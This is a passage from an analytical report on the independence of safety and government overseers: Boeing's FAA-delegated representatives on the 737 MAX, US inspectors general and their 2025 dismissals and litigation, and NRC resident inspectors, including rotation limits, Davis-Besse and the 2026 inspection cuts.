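The FAA used to appoint these representatives individually. Some were company employees and others were independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created a programme, fully introduced by 2009, that let experienced manufacturers make the appointments. Boeing came to appoint and manage about 1,500 representatives, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. The FAA office that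 supervised them had about two dozen engineers.

Boeing had also paid the representatives under the old system, so the main changes were in who selected them and whom they reported to. Boeing's managers and advisers now stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. A former Boeing engineer who had served under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

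The FAA also delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the 737 MAX project advanced, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. It approved the aircraft in March 2017. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

The House committee found that Boeing's representatives knew of several problems they did not report to the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several representatives knew of this test. In 2016, another representative asked whether MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question internally and decided that no requirement was violated. No rule required the representatives to tell the FAA about either matter.

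In a November 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA opened investigations into possible pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020). In an FAA survey between May and July 2021, 35% of the Boeing employees raised concerns about conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, according to Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. That August, FAA manager Ian Won wrote to Boeing that the company's structure seemed to strongly influence how representatives were appointed and managed. He thought this left "ample opportunity for interference", according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

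These surveys show that many representatives felt pressure, but not that the change in appointments caused it, since nobody had asked the same questions under the old system. The representatives the FAA appointed under that system had also depended on Boeing or other clients for their income, and the FAA seldom dismissed them. In one case, the FAA took more than three years to remove a representative whose work had worried it.

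In a survey of the FAA's own safety employees, 56% of respondents from the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety employees replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. But the House committee found cases in which senior FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour. Having an outside body appoint the overseers offers limited protection if the people making the appointments share the manufacturer's priorities.

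### The FAA's veto under the 2020 law

Congress changed the appointment rules in December 2020. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer still proposes each new representative, but since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve or reject the person within 30 days. The agency can withdraw its approval at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. It must offer the person an appeal within the agency, but no court can review the decision. It cannot give the power of approval back to the manufacturer.

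The FAA can veto Boeing's candidates, much as audit committees in practice can veto an auditor that managers prefer. But Boeing can still keep out an engineer it finds awkward by not nominating them. The qualifications listed in the law cover skill, knowledge, character and past violations, but not the candidate's ties to the manufacturer. Representatives may still be employees of the manufacturer, which can then control their pay and careers.

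The law now addresses some of this pressure by fining supervisors at companies that build large aircraft if they interfere with a representative's work. Interference includes giving representatives tasks that conflict with their certification duties. In a case from the Senate Commerce Committee, a Mr Kucera had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing General Electric's engines to pass the same tests. However, a representative must first report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and then informs the FAA.

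### Selection, payment and verification

None of these cases isolates the effect of selection. In Gujarat, selection, payment and checking all changed together, and the Boeing case has no comparison group. The bond study comes closest to isolating the effect of payment, but an issuer that pays for a rating can also threaten to take its business elsewhere. Payment usually brings some influence over selection, so a reform that changes only one may leave the overseen body with much of its old influence.

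Honest reports also achieve little unless somebody acts on them. The worst polluters in Gujarat cut their pollution because they faced closure, while plants slightly over the limit mostly didn't change. At the FAA, managers could overrule their own technical experts even when the experts were right.

Verification has the most direct evidence behind it, but it worked in Gujarat because emissions were easy to measure. An engineering college could resample the same chimney ten days later. But a bond may take years to default, and a design flaw may stay hidden until an aircraft crashes. When nobody can quickly repeat the overseer's measurement, rewarding accuracy and catching lenient reports are much harder, and more depends on who can appoint and dismiss the overseer. Inspectors general often face this problem, because many of their findings are judgements about how officials behaved.

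## Inspectors general in US federal agencies

An inspector general runs an office that audits and investigates the federal agency it belongs to. *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, describes these two kinds of work. Auditors check whether programmes comply with the law and achieve what Congress funded them to do. Investigators examine people, such as an official or contractor accused of fraud by a caller to the office's hotline. The agency must issue a formal decision on every audit finding, and the office refers evidence of a crime to the Department of Justice. But an inspector general cannot order the agency to change anything, so the office depends on its access to information and its freedom to report what it finds.

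### The 1978 Act

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, while trying to restore public trust after the Watergate scandal. More than 70 inspectors general now hold posts created by statute, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. The President nominates 36 of them, including those at the Cabinet departments, subject to Senate confirmation.

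The President must choose inspectors general without regard to party, and on the basis of integrity and demonstrated ability in at least one of seven fields. OpenJurist's *5 USC Appendix 3* lists these as accounting, auditing, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration and investigations. Most senior lawyers and administrators could meet this test, and in practice the President and the Senate decide whether a nominee does.

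At smaller federal bodies, the heads of the bodies being overseen appoint the inspectors general. Even so, some of these inspectors general have stronger formal protection against removal than those the President nominates, such as the Pentagon's. Where a board runs the agency, two-thirds of its members must agree to a removal in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2020). At the Postal Service, seven of the nine governors must agree, and they must have cause.

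The Inspector General Act places a presidentially appointed inspector general under the "general supervision" of the agency's head or deputy, and nobody else in the agency may supervise the inspector general. But at most agencies, neither the head nor the deputy may stop the inspector general from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena, according to the official text on govinfo. The Act also entitles the inspector general's office to see the agency's records.

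Inspectors general report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. The Act requires them to keep both "fully and currently informed" about problems and about progress in fixing them, according to the text published by HUD OIG, the housing department's inspector general's office. Every six months, the inspector general gives the agency's head a report on the office's work. The head may not edit the report and has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 to publish it, so an agency can legally keep a report it dislikes from the public for three months.

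### How removal protection grew

The original Act let the President dismiss an inspector general for any reason but required the President to tell both houses of Congress what it was. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general on the day he took office in January 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). A House committee later concluded that the removals had disrupted the offices' work, but had done much more damage by giving the impression that inspectors general were ordinary political appointees who leave with each administration. Later presidents mostly kept the inspectors general they inherited, although the law did not require it.

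In 2008 Congress required the President to give the reasons for removing an inspector general at least 30 days before the removal took effect. The delay gives members of Congress time to object and the inspector general time to finish or hand over sensitive work. But the reasons could still be vague. In 2009 Senator Joe Lieberman and others wrote to President Barack Obama to ask for a fuller explanation of a removal.

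President Donald Trump removed several inspectors general in 2020. He gave Congress notice each time and wrote that he "no longer" had confidence in the official, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*. A bipartisan group of senators replied that saying he had lost confidence was not a sufficient reason. The House passed a bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*, that would have allowed removal only on listed grounds, such as inefficiency, malfeasance or abuse of authority, but it did not become law.

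Congress instead passed the Securing Inspector General Independence Act of 2022, which requires the "substantive rationale" to include detailed reasons specific to the case. The Act still does not limit what those reasons can be, so a President who explained in detail that an inspector general's reports had embarrassed the administration would arguably have complied.

The 2022 law also made it harder for a President to dismiss an inspector general and put an ally in charge of the office. The inspector general's first assistant now takes over by default. The President may choose someone else only if that person is already an inspector general or a senior employee of an inspector general's office who had worked there for more than 90 days before the vacancy. The President must also explain the choice to Congress.

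### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, though counts vary slightly and Lawfare gives 18. Each received a two-sentence email from the White House personnel office that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their access to computers, networks and buildings. Trump had not notified Congress. Among Cabinet departments, only Justice and Homeland Security kept their inspectors general.

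Many of the inspectors general Trump dismissed were his own appointees from his first term, according to a Washington Post report cited in PBS's *Trump fires more than a dozen independent inspectors general at government agencies*. The White House, however, called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued on 12 February. They had overseen the departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, State, Agriculture, Education and Labor, and the Small Business Administration. They asked the court to declare that they still held their posts, to stop the government from obstructing them and to award them back pay. The government's lawyers replied that the limits on removing inspectors general violated the President's constitutional powers.

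District Judge Ana Reyes refused emergency relief two days later and heard the full arguments in March. She doubted that reinstatement would achieve much, because the President could immediately put the inspectors general on leave and then dismiss them again with proper notice. But she was uncomfortable with letting the President break the law without consequence.

By June, while she was still considering the case, Trump's nominees to replace two of the plaintiffs, the inspectors general at Veterans Affairs and Labor, were advancing in the Senate, and the plaintiffs asked her to rule quickly.

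On 24 September 2025, Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, since he had given Congress neither the notice nor the reasons it required, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*. But she did not reinstate the eight inspectors general. A court will order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, and she held that losing 30 days in the post was not irreparable, since Trump could lawfully remove them a month after they returned.

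The ruling exposed a weakness in the notice rule. The rule mainly protects Congress's chance to object, but the inspectors general brought the suit, and they had lost only a month's work. A President who follows the rule can still dismiss any inspector general, so a court that enforces it can do little more than delay a dismissal.

Reyes postponed her decision on back pay because the Supreme Court was about to hear a case on the President's power to dismiss officials. She described the precedents limiting this power as "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice", according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*.

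### Trump v. Slaughter

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and a President could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

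In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the FTC commissioners' protection from removal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, and that the President cannot be responsible for officials he or she cannot remove. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the protection in 1935. The ruling extends the line of cases that in 2010 ended removal protection for board members of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors.

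On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Three justices dissented, asking why the central bank alone should be exempt and warning that the questions the majority left unanswered would cause chaos in the lower courts.

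In *Slaughter*, the Court did not decide whether the notice rule for inspectors general is valid. The rule is weaker than the FTC's protection because it lets the President dismiss an inspector general for any reason. Its defenders can argue that a letter and a 30-day wait leave the President in full control, but the government can answer that an official whom the President must keep for another month is not removable at will. A stronger rule, like the one the House passed in 2020, now looks much harder to defend.

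The Court also left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who answer to someone below the President. Many inspectors general appointed by agency heads may be inferior officers, so the Postal Service's rule could survive. But *Slaughter* probably lets the President dismiss board members at will at many agencies, and a rule requiring the board's consent would then protect an inspector general only until the board changes.

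Lower courts have not treated the decision as ending every limit on dismissal. In October 2026 a federal judge, Jesse Furman, upheld civil-service protections for a dismissed prosecutor, as Wagner reported in *Judge* (2026). Furman thought the government's argument against them would upset the constitutional balance. Career civil servants do most of the work in inspectors general's offices, and often run them when the top post is empty, so protecting them from dismissal may matter as much as protecting the inspector general.

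The inspectors general's lawsuit resumed after *Slaughter*. In July 2026, Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and to arrange a conference for late August. A year and a half after the dismissals, she had not awarded the plaintiffs anything.

### The replacements

By spring 2026 Trump had removed about 20 inspectors general in his second term, and the Senate had confirmed eight of his nominees, according to Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*. Several came from among the people they now oversee. Cheryl Mason had been a senior adviser to the Veterans Affairs secretary, Doug Collins, before she became the department's inspector general. Anthony D'Esposito, the Labor Department's inspector general, had been a Republican congressman.

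Mason's case shows how an overseer can weaken oversight without stopping an investigation. Her office used to publish early alerts about especially worrying problems. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, which draws on interviews with her and employees of several offices, reports that she ended the alerts after Collins's staff complained that they distracted senior officials. Drafts show that she also cut passages from a report on how a loss of primary care doctors had affected the department's health system. Mason told NOTUS that the alerts were burdensome and had little effect, and she told staff that the cut passages were outside the report's scope. She said she passes on the secretary's concerns but makes the final decisions alone.

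Defense Department staff proposed a review of how the military chose targets in its strikes on boats suspected of smuggling cocaine. The new inspector general, Platte Moring, froze the proposal. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review could become "highly political", according to a New York Times report that Executive Functions cites. The Inspector General Act lets the defense secretary block a review to protect national security, such as when it needs access to sensitive operational plans. But the Act has no remedy for an inspector general who voluntarily holds back a review.

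Broadwater's *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (New York Times, 2026) reports that several replacement inspectors general have turned towards alleged fraud in the states instead of the federal agencies they are supposed to check. Their job includes investigating fraud in federally funded programmes, and a state can misuse federal money, but this choice also spares the administration's own officials from scrutiny.

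The record is mixed. D'Esposito's office investigated Trump's Labor Secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, over allegations including travel fraud. Her chief of staff and his deputy resigned, and she later stepped down. But NOTUS reported that D'Esposito, soon after arriving, had dismissed the career official leading the investigation, and that his office had still not published its report by August 2026.

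Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, is another overseer who is hard to judge by who appointed him. Trump appointed him in his first term, and in 2024 his fellow inspectors general recommended that President Joe Biden consider removing him for misconduct. Yet in March 2026 Cuffari told Congress that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem and her team had "systematically obstructed" his office, which was investigating her $220 million advertising campaign. Trump later dismissed her over the campaign. Executive Functions suggests that Cuffari may have succeeded because the White House wanted her out anyway.

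In late 2026 six more inspector general nominations were before the Senate, where Democrats were due to take control in January. The nominations were for Interior, Education, State, Housing and Urban Development, NASA and the General Services Administration, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026). The Interior nominee, Dennis Kirk, co-wrote a chapter on managing the federal bureaucracy for Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term. A Democratic congressman said Kirk was already working in the inspector general's office before his formal nomination. Kirk promised the Senate independent oversight, and the Republican committee chairman, Mike Lee, called him well qualified.

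### Vacancies and acting heads

Most inspector general posts that require Senate confirmation were still vacant in spring 2026. Executive Functions argues that a vacancy may now be better for oversight than an appointment. Under the 2022 law, the acting inspector general usually comes from within the office. The administration had generally followed the law's rules on who may serve, though it insisted in letters to Congress that it was doing so voluntarily.

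Before the Senate confirmed Moring, the career official Steven Stebbins was the Defense Department's acting inspector general. He completed a very critical report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's part in "Signalgate", in which senior officials used a commercial messaging app to discuss a military strike. The leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee had formally asked Stebbins for that review, while Moring does not appear to have faced similar pressure to review the boat strikes. The difference may therefore be due as much to Congress as to the two men.

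Acting heads are also easy to replace. In May 2025 René Rocque, the Education Department's acting inspector general, complained to the education secretary about "unreasonable denials and delays" while her office was reviewing deep staff cuts at the department. She also notified Congress, and Trump replaced her soon afterwards. The law required her replacement to come from an inspector general's office, but it did not require Trump to keep an acting head who had complained.

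The department then went through several leaders. Mark Priebe, a senior official in the office, became acting head in December 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the time limit for an acting head had already expired on 19 November. GAO reported the breach to the President in September 2026, in *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, and reported a breach at Commerce the same day.

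Trump had nominated someone else for the Education post in May 2026, but in September he withdrew that nomination and nominated Priebe, who had by then applied to become Rhode Island's inspector general. Priebe left the Education Department on the day of his nomination, and Rocque returned as acting head. Such turnover makes it hard for staff to know who would support them in a dispute with the department.

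### Budgets and the council

The executive branch proposes the budgets of the inspectors general who oversee it. For fiscal 2027, the White House asked Congress to give the offices at Cabinet departments an average of 12% less than in 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*. It proposed cuts of 28% at Interior and Justice, but only 6% at Defense and 2% at Health and Human Services, where the Senate had recently confirmed Trump's nominees for inspector general. The smaller cuts at those two departments look like a reward for friendly overseers, although the State Department, which had no confirmed inspector general, faced a cut of only 4%. The year before, Congress had rejected many of the cuts Trump sought to agency budgets, according to Government Executive (2026).

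The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency coordinates the offices. The administration put a hold on its funding in 2025, as Newhouse reported in *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026). A House bill with Republican support would abolish the council and move some of its work to the White House budget office. The council's members elected Mason to lead it in 2026.

### What the offices produce

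The Partnership for Public Service found that inspector general offices at Cabinet departments issued an average of 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports between October 2025 and March 2026 than in a typical half-year between 2020 and 2024. The Education Department's office issued 66% fewer audit reports. The average office lost 19% of its staff between December 2024 and May 2026.

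The three offices that had lost the largest share of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports:

| Department | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

The Partnership suggests that investigations decline first because offices can usually choose whether to open them, which seems plausible. But the figures do not show that dismissals or vacancies caused the fall. A shutdown closed much of the government for 43 of the 182 days in the period, and an office that stopped work entirely for those days would have lost about a quarter of its output. Many offices probably kept some people working, and the shutdown cannot explain falls of more than half, but it could account for much of the average decline.

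The Partnership also did not compare offices that had confirmed heads with those that had acting heads or none. The Education Department's inspector general's office lost a quarter of its staff during the same months that it repeatedly changed leaders, so its figures cannot be used to separate the effect of losing staff from the effect of changing leaders.

Counting reports is also a weak measure because, as the Partnership acknowledges, a report on a single building counts as much as one on an entire department. Arrests and recovered money are more concrete. In the six months to September 2024, the four offices whose investigative output later fell most reported 200 arrests, 189 convictions and $155 million saved or recovered. But an inspector general could increase all of these by pursuing small frauds by outsiders and leaving senior officials alone. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026)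 argue that inspectors general should focus more on outcomes than on outputs such as these.

Some agencies have also withheld information from their inspectors general. The Homeland Security Department delayed or refused its inspector general's requests more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing "management preference". It denied the office access to at least eight databases, according to *Undoing Accountability*, a report by Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the administration. The inspector general's office at the Education Department said the department would not even provide an organisation chart. An inspector general can report such refusals to Congress, but depends on Congress or the agency's head to act on them.

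Staff may also censor themselves. Employees in several offices told NOTUS that they avoided work that might attract attention, and one senior official described acting heads as too frightened to do anything. These are mostly anonymous accounts from people unhappy with the changes, so they may not represent the offices as a whole. But an investigation that an office never proposes leaves no record, so interviews may be the only way to learn about it.

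### Who should be able to dismiss an inspector general

Supporters of the President's removal power argue that voters can punish a President for a badly run department but cannot vote out an inspector general. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that making officials independent of the President does not make them answerable to the people and often makes them more dependent on Congress. This concern applies strongly to inspectors general, who already report to Congress and whose findings can help the President's opponents there.

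Inspectors general can also abuse their position or do their work badly, as Cuffari's colleagues thought he had, so someone must be able to remove them. If the grounds for removal are narrow, a poor inspector general can fight dismissal for years.

The case for protecting inspectors general from dismissal is that the President has a personal stake in their findings, because Cabinet secretaries are the President's appointees and a scandal in their departments damages the President too. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump dismissed as inspector general at Interior, argued in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs* (2025) that inspectors general give a distrustful public an unbiased source of information. The dissenters in *Slaughter* also argued that the Constitution has no general rule on removing officials, and that early American writers and judges disagreed about the question.

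An inspector general who only audits and reports cannot change policy, so protection from removal would take little control from the President. It would mainly stop the President from controlling what the public learns. The argument from elections even supports some protection, because voters cannot hold a President responsible for failures they never hear about.

But besides reporting, inspectors general have investigators who issue subpoenas and make arrests, which is much closer to the executive power that the Supreme Court wants the President to control. A law protecting auditors might be more likely to survive in court if Congress separated their work from criminal investigation, but the auditors would then be less able to follow evidence of fraud.

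Congress could also rely more on the GAO, which is outside the executive branch. A President would find it harder to pressure the GAO's staff, but they need information that the agencies hold. One GAO employee told NOTUS that the office had decided not to start a couple of inquiries in 2025 because they "were not going to go anywhere".

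## Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employs the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants, trains them, and decides when they move from one plant to another. It can also fine a plant or order it to shut down.

Nuclear plants pay for their inspections but do not choose the inspectors. The NRC gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and it bills each plant for the hours that inspectors work there. If a resident inspector helps at another plant, that plant pays for the time. Because the money goes to the agency, a plant that dislikes its inspector cannot withhold the inspector's salary or hire a more lenient one. But plants pay for each hour of inspection, so the industry has a reason to press for fewer hours.

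### From visits to permanent posts

Until the late 1970s, the NRC's inspectors worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, much of it reading records, according to GAO's 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*. They had little time to watch people work or take their own measurements.

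The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a trial of resident inspectors in June 1974. The trial ran until October 1976 and convinced the staff that stationing inspectors at plants made better use of their time. The staff then compared five arrangements, ranging from keeping the existing visits to having an inspector in the control room day and night, as Callan recounted in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997). They recommended an inspector who worked at the plant full-time but not around the clock.

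The NRC's commissioners approved the plan in June 1977, and the first 20 inspectors moved to their plants in 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC sped up the programme. By 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum 2014).

Congress worried that one resident inspector might not know enough to oversee a whole plant, and that daily contact with the plant's staff might make an inspector less objective. The NRC addressed the first concern by sending specialists from its regional offices to support the residents. Its measures to address the second included a limit on how long an inspector could stay at a plant and a plan to put at least two inspectors at each operating site, which it could not fully afford at first.

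### What a resident inspector does

Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), sites with one or two reactors now have two resident inspectors, and sites with three reactors have three. The agency can grant exceptions. In 2022 it had about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

On an ordinary day, an inspector might read the operators' logbook in the control room, watch a test of a safety pump and walk through part of the plant looking for leaks or damage. Inspectors also check whether the plant has fixed known problems, and employees can bring them safety concerns. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, describes the inspectors' access to the plant as "unfettered" in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*.

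Resident inspectors see only a small sample of what happens at a plant, and they choose what to examine partly by how serious a failure would be. Each site must receive at least 50 hours of inspection a year at night, on weekends or on holidays, and the NRC tells inspectors to keep these visits unpredictable. If all the resident inspectors are away, the NRC should normally send a replacement within three working days.

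When inspectors find a problem, they tell the plant, which must correct it. If the problem is minor, the inspection report normally leaves it out and the plant tracks it. If it is more serious, the inspector discusses it with a supervisor at the regional office before presenting it formally to the plant's managers. Regional managers then oversee the decisions on how serious it is and whether to penalise the plant, according to the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Reactor Facilities* (2005). The agency grades findings by colour, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red. A finding above green generally brings extra inspections.

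So a plant gains little by winning over its resident inspector if the regional office remains strict. But the regional office can also be lenient. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that for years the NRC's regions recorded very different numbers of green findings under the same rules, with the widest gap in 2013. The NRC responded with guidance and training, which narrowed the gap.

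In 2026 the agency also put the heads of its regional offices under a Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector at headquarters. According to the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*, higher-level decisions will go to this official for consistency. The new office also took over the agency's investigators and much of its enforcement staff, who used to work in separate offices. Inspectors and investigators may now share information more easily, but a single lenient director could do more damage.

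### Rules against capture

The NRC's early rules strictly limited inspectors' ties to the companies they regulated. Inspectors could not accept a meal or a drink from a company, except for a TV dinner at the plant during an inspection, or go out to eat with its employees, even if they paid for themselves. They could not own shares in the companies they regulated, or seek a job with a company while dealing with it for the NRC. The GAO reported that when a regional inspector accepted free show tickets from a utility's employee, the NRC suspended him for 30 days without pay and barred him from inspecting that utility's plant.

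Today inspectors must tell their managers about any earlier relationship with the plant's staff or contractors. Under the 2005 rules, each must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, which lets them compare it with their own plant. One inspector told the GAO that it was hard to judge whether a plant was clean enough without seeing others.

Supervisors watch for signs that an inspector has grown too close to the plant. Under the 2005 rules, they are to speak with their resident inspectors several times a week, accompany each one on an inspection at least once a year and write a yearly assessment of the inspector's objectivity. They check whether the inspector independently verifies information from the plant and whether the facts support the inspector's findings.

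The NRC defines objectivity as being neither partial to a plant nor antagonistic towards it. Its senior managers therefore ask plant executives what they think of the agency's work, including any conflicts over findings. This can expose an inspector who bullies staff or invents requirements, but it also lets a plant complain about one who is merely strict. Managers have to check whether a complaint is valid before acting on it.

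The early rules also treated agreement with regional managers as a sign of objectivity. A good inspector would generally judge the seriousness of an event as they did and support their final decisions. When the managers are strict, this test helps to identify an inspector who makes excuses for a plant. If the managers favour the industry, it would count against an inspector who resisted them.

### How long an inspector may stay

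The NRC has changed the maximum stay at one plant five times:

| Year | Maximum stay | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and moving costs, with no sign of lost objectivity |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's warning that forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | To protect objectivity and bring a fresh look at each plant |
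| 1998 | 7 years | To save money on moves |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty in filling posts |

Only the 1988 change was mainly about objectivity. The other four relaxed the limit because moving inspectors was expensive or the agency could not find enough of them. The commissioners approved the latest increase in September 2025 (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2025), and the ten-year limit is now in the inspection manual. An inspector who has left a plant can normally return as a resident only after four years in other posts.

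Moving an inspector costs money and can also reduce safety. Reactors and operating procedures differ from plant to plant, and residents told the GAO that they needed one to two years to get to know a new plant well. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had seemed isolated, which led them to deeper problems. With a three-year limit, an inspector might have to leave soon after reaching this point.

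Forced moves can also make people quit. When the NRC began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, the share of reactor inspectors who left each year rose from 3.5% to 17%. Most of those who left were regional inspectors who had been told to move or expected to be. In 1983 the NRC estimated that a resident inspector would lose an average of $7,700 on each relocation, because federal allowances did not cover the full cost. Congress had declined to approve higher payments for this group alone, though later changes to moving benefits helped somewhat.

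By the 1990s the programme was short of experienced inspectors. Callan, then the NRC's top staff official, reported that the share of residents leaving the programme each year rose from 11% in 1994 to 22.3% in 1997. Of the 39 who left in 1997, 17 left the NRC, and only one of those 17 retired. Residents below senior rank had been at their current plant for an average of 1.36 years, down from 1.79 in 1994. The inspectors themselves estimated that many of them were still learning how their plant worked.

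When the NRC advertised these vacancies, almost nobody inside the agency applied. It often filled them with people who had never worked there, and sent some trainees to plants within six months of hiring them, before they had qualified. The five-year limit on an inspector's stay at one plant had been in place since 1988, so it cannot explain the rise in departures on its own. But each compulsory move created another post to fill when candidates were scarce.

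Callan thought the five-year limit had helped keep inspectors objective, but gave no measurements. Canada had kept resident inspectors at its plants for about 20 years without making them move, and its regulator told the GAO it had found no case of an inspector losing objectivity. This is weak evidence, because a regulator that shared its inspectors' outlook might not notice a problem. Neither country compared inspectors who stayed with inspectors who moved, so the right limit is largely a matter of judgement.

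Independent appointment does not guarantee a good choice of inspector either. In a 2014 survey by the NRC's inspector general, 19% of resident inspectors thought the agency did not properly consider expertise and background when it assigned people to plants. Lochbaum, who had taught at the NRC's training centre, recalled that the agency put a new recruit with 30 years' experience of one type of reactor on a course about the other type.

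The agency now tracks vacancies and experience at each site, and offers departing residents an anonymous survey. The form in the NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024) lists possible reasons for leaving, including pay, long commutes, an unwillingness to move, and management that "promotes industry over adequate safety". Seven resident offices were still below 90% of their full staffing in 2025, according to the NRC. To make the job more attractive, the commissioners agreed to let inspectors telework full-time for up to three years at the end of a posting, which can spare them a move.

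### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and, over several years, eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, kept the coolant in. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown.

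The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse while the reactor's lid corroded. The inspectors knew about some warning signs, such as boric acid deposits and rust particles that kept clogging filters, but did not recognise what these meant. The NRC concluded in its own review that the company had not given safety enough attention, and that the agency itself had failed to put together information it already had or follow up on leaks at other plants. The company later accepted responsibility for false statements its employees had made to the NRC about the lid.

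The agency also missed a chance to find the hole sooner. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year so that the company could check the nozzles for cracks. The NRC instead let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general found that the NRC did this largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown, but the NRC's chairman disputed the finding.

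The company had not chosen the inspectors, so changing who appointed them would not have helped. The resident inspectors needed to know more about corrosion and to get more reliable information from the company. The officials at agency headquarters who decided when the plant had to shut down did not depend on the company for their jobs either, but they still gave weight to its costs.

### The inspection cuts of 2026

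In 2024 Congress passed the bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to look for ways to improve its plant inspections. In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which required the agency to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens". The order also capped the fees the NRC could recover, according to Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*.

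In February 2026 King, who now holds Callan's former post, proposed cutting baseline inspections, which every plant receives whatever its record. Together with changes the agency had already made, the plan would reduce them by 38%, from 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site to about 1,250. The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March, as Herrera recorded in *Staff Requirements* (2026).

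The commissioners cut engineering inspections, which look for hidden design faults in safety equipment, further than the staff had proposed. These inspections took an average of 280 hours a year. The staff proposed 175 hours every year, but the commissioners chose 175 hours every three years, or about 58 hours a year. Another inspection, done by a team, checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The staff wanted to merge it into other work, but the commissioners kept it in a smaller form, once every three years.

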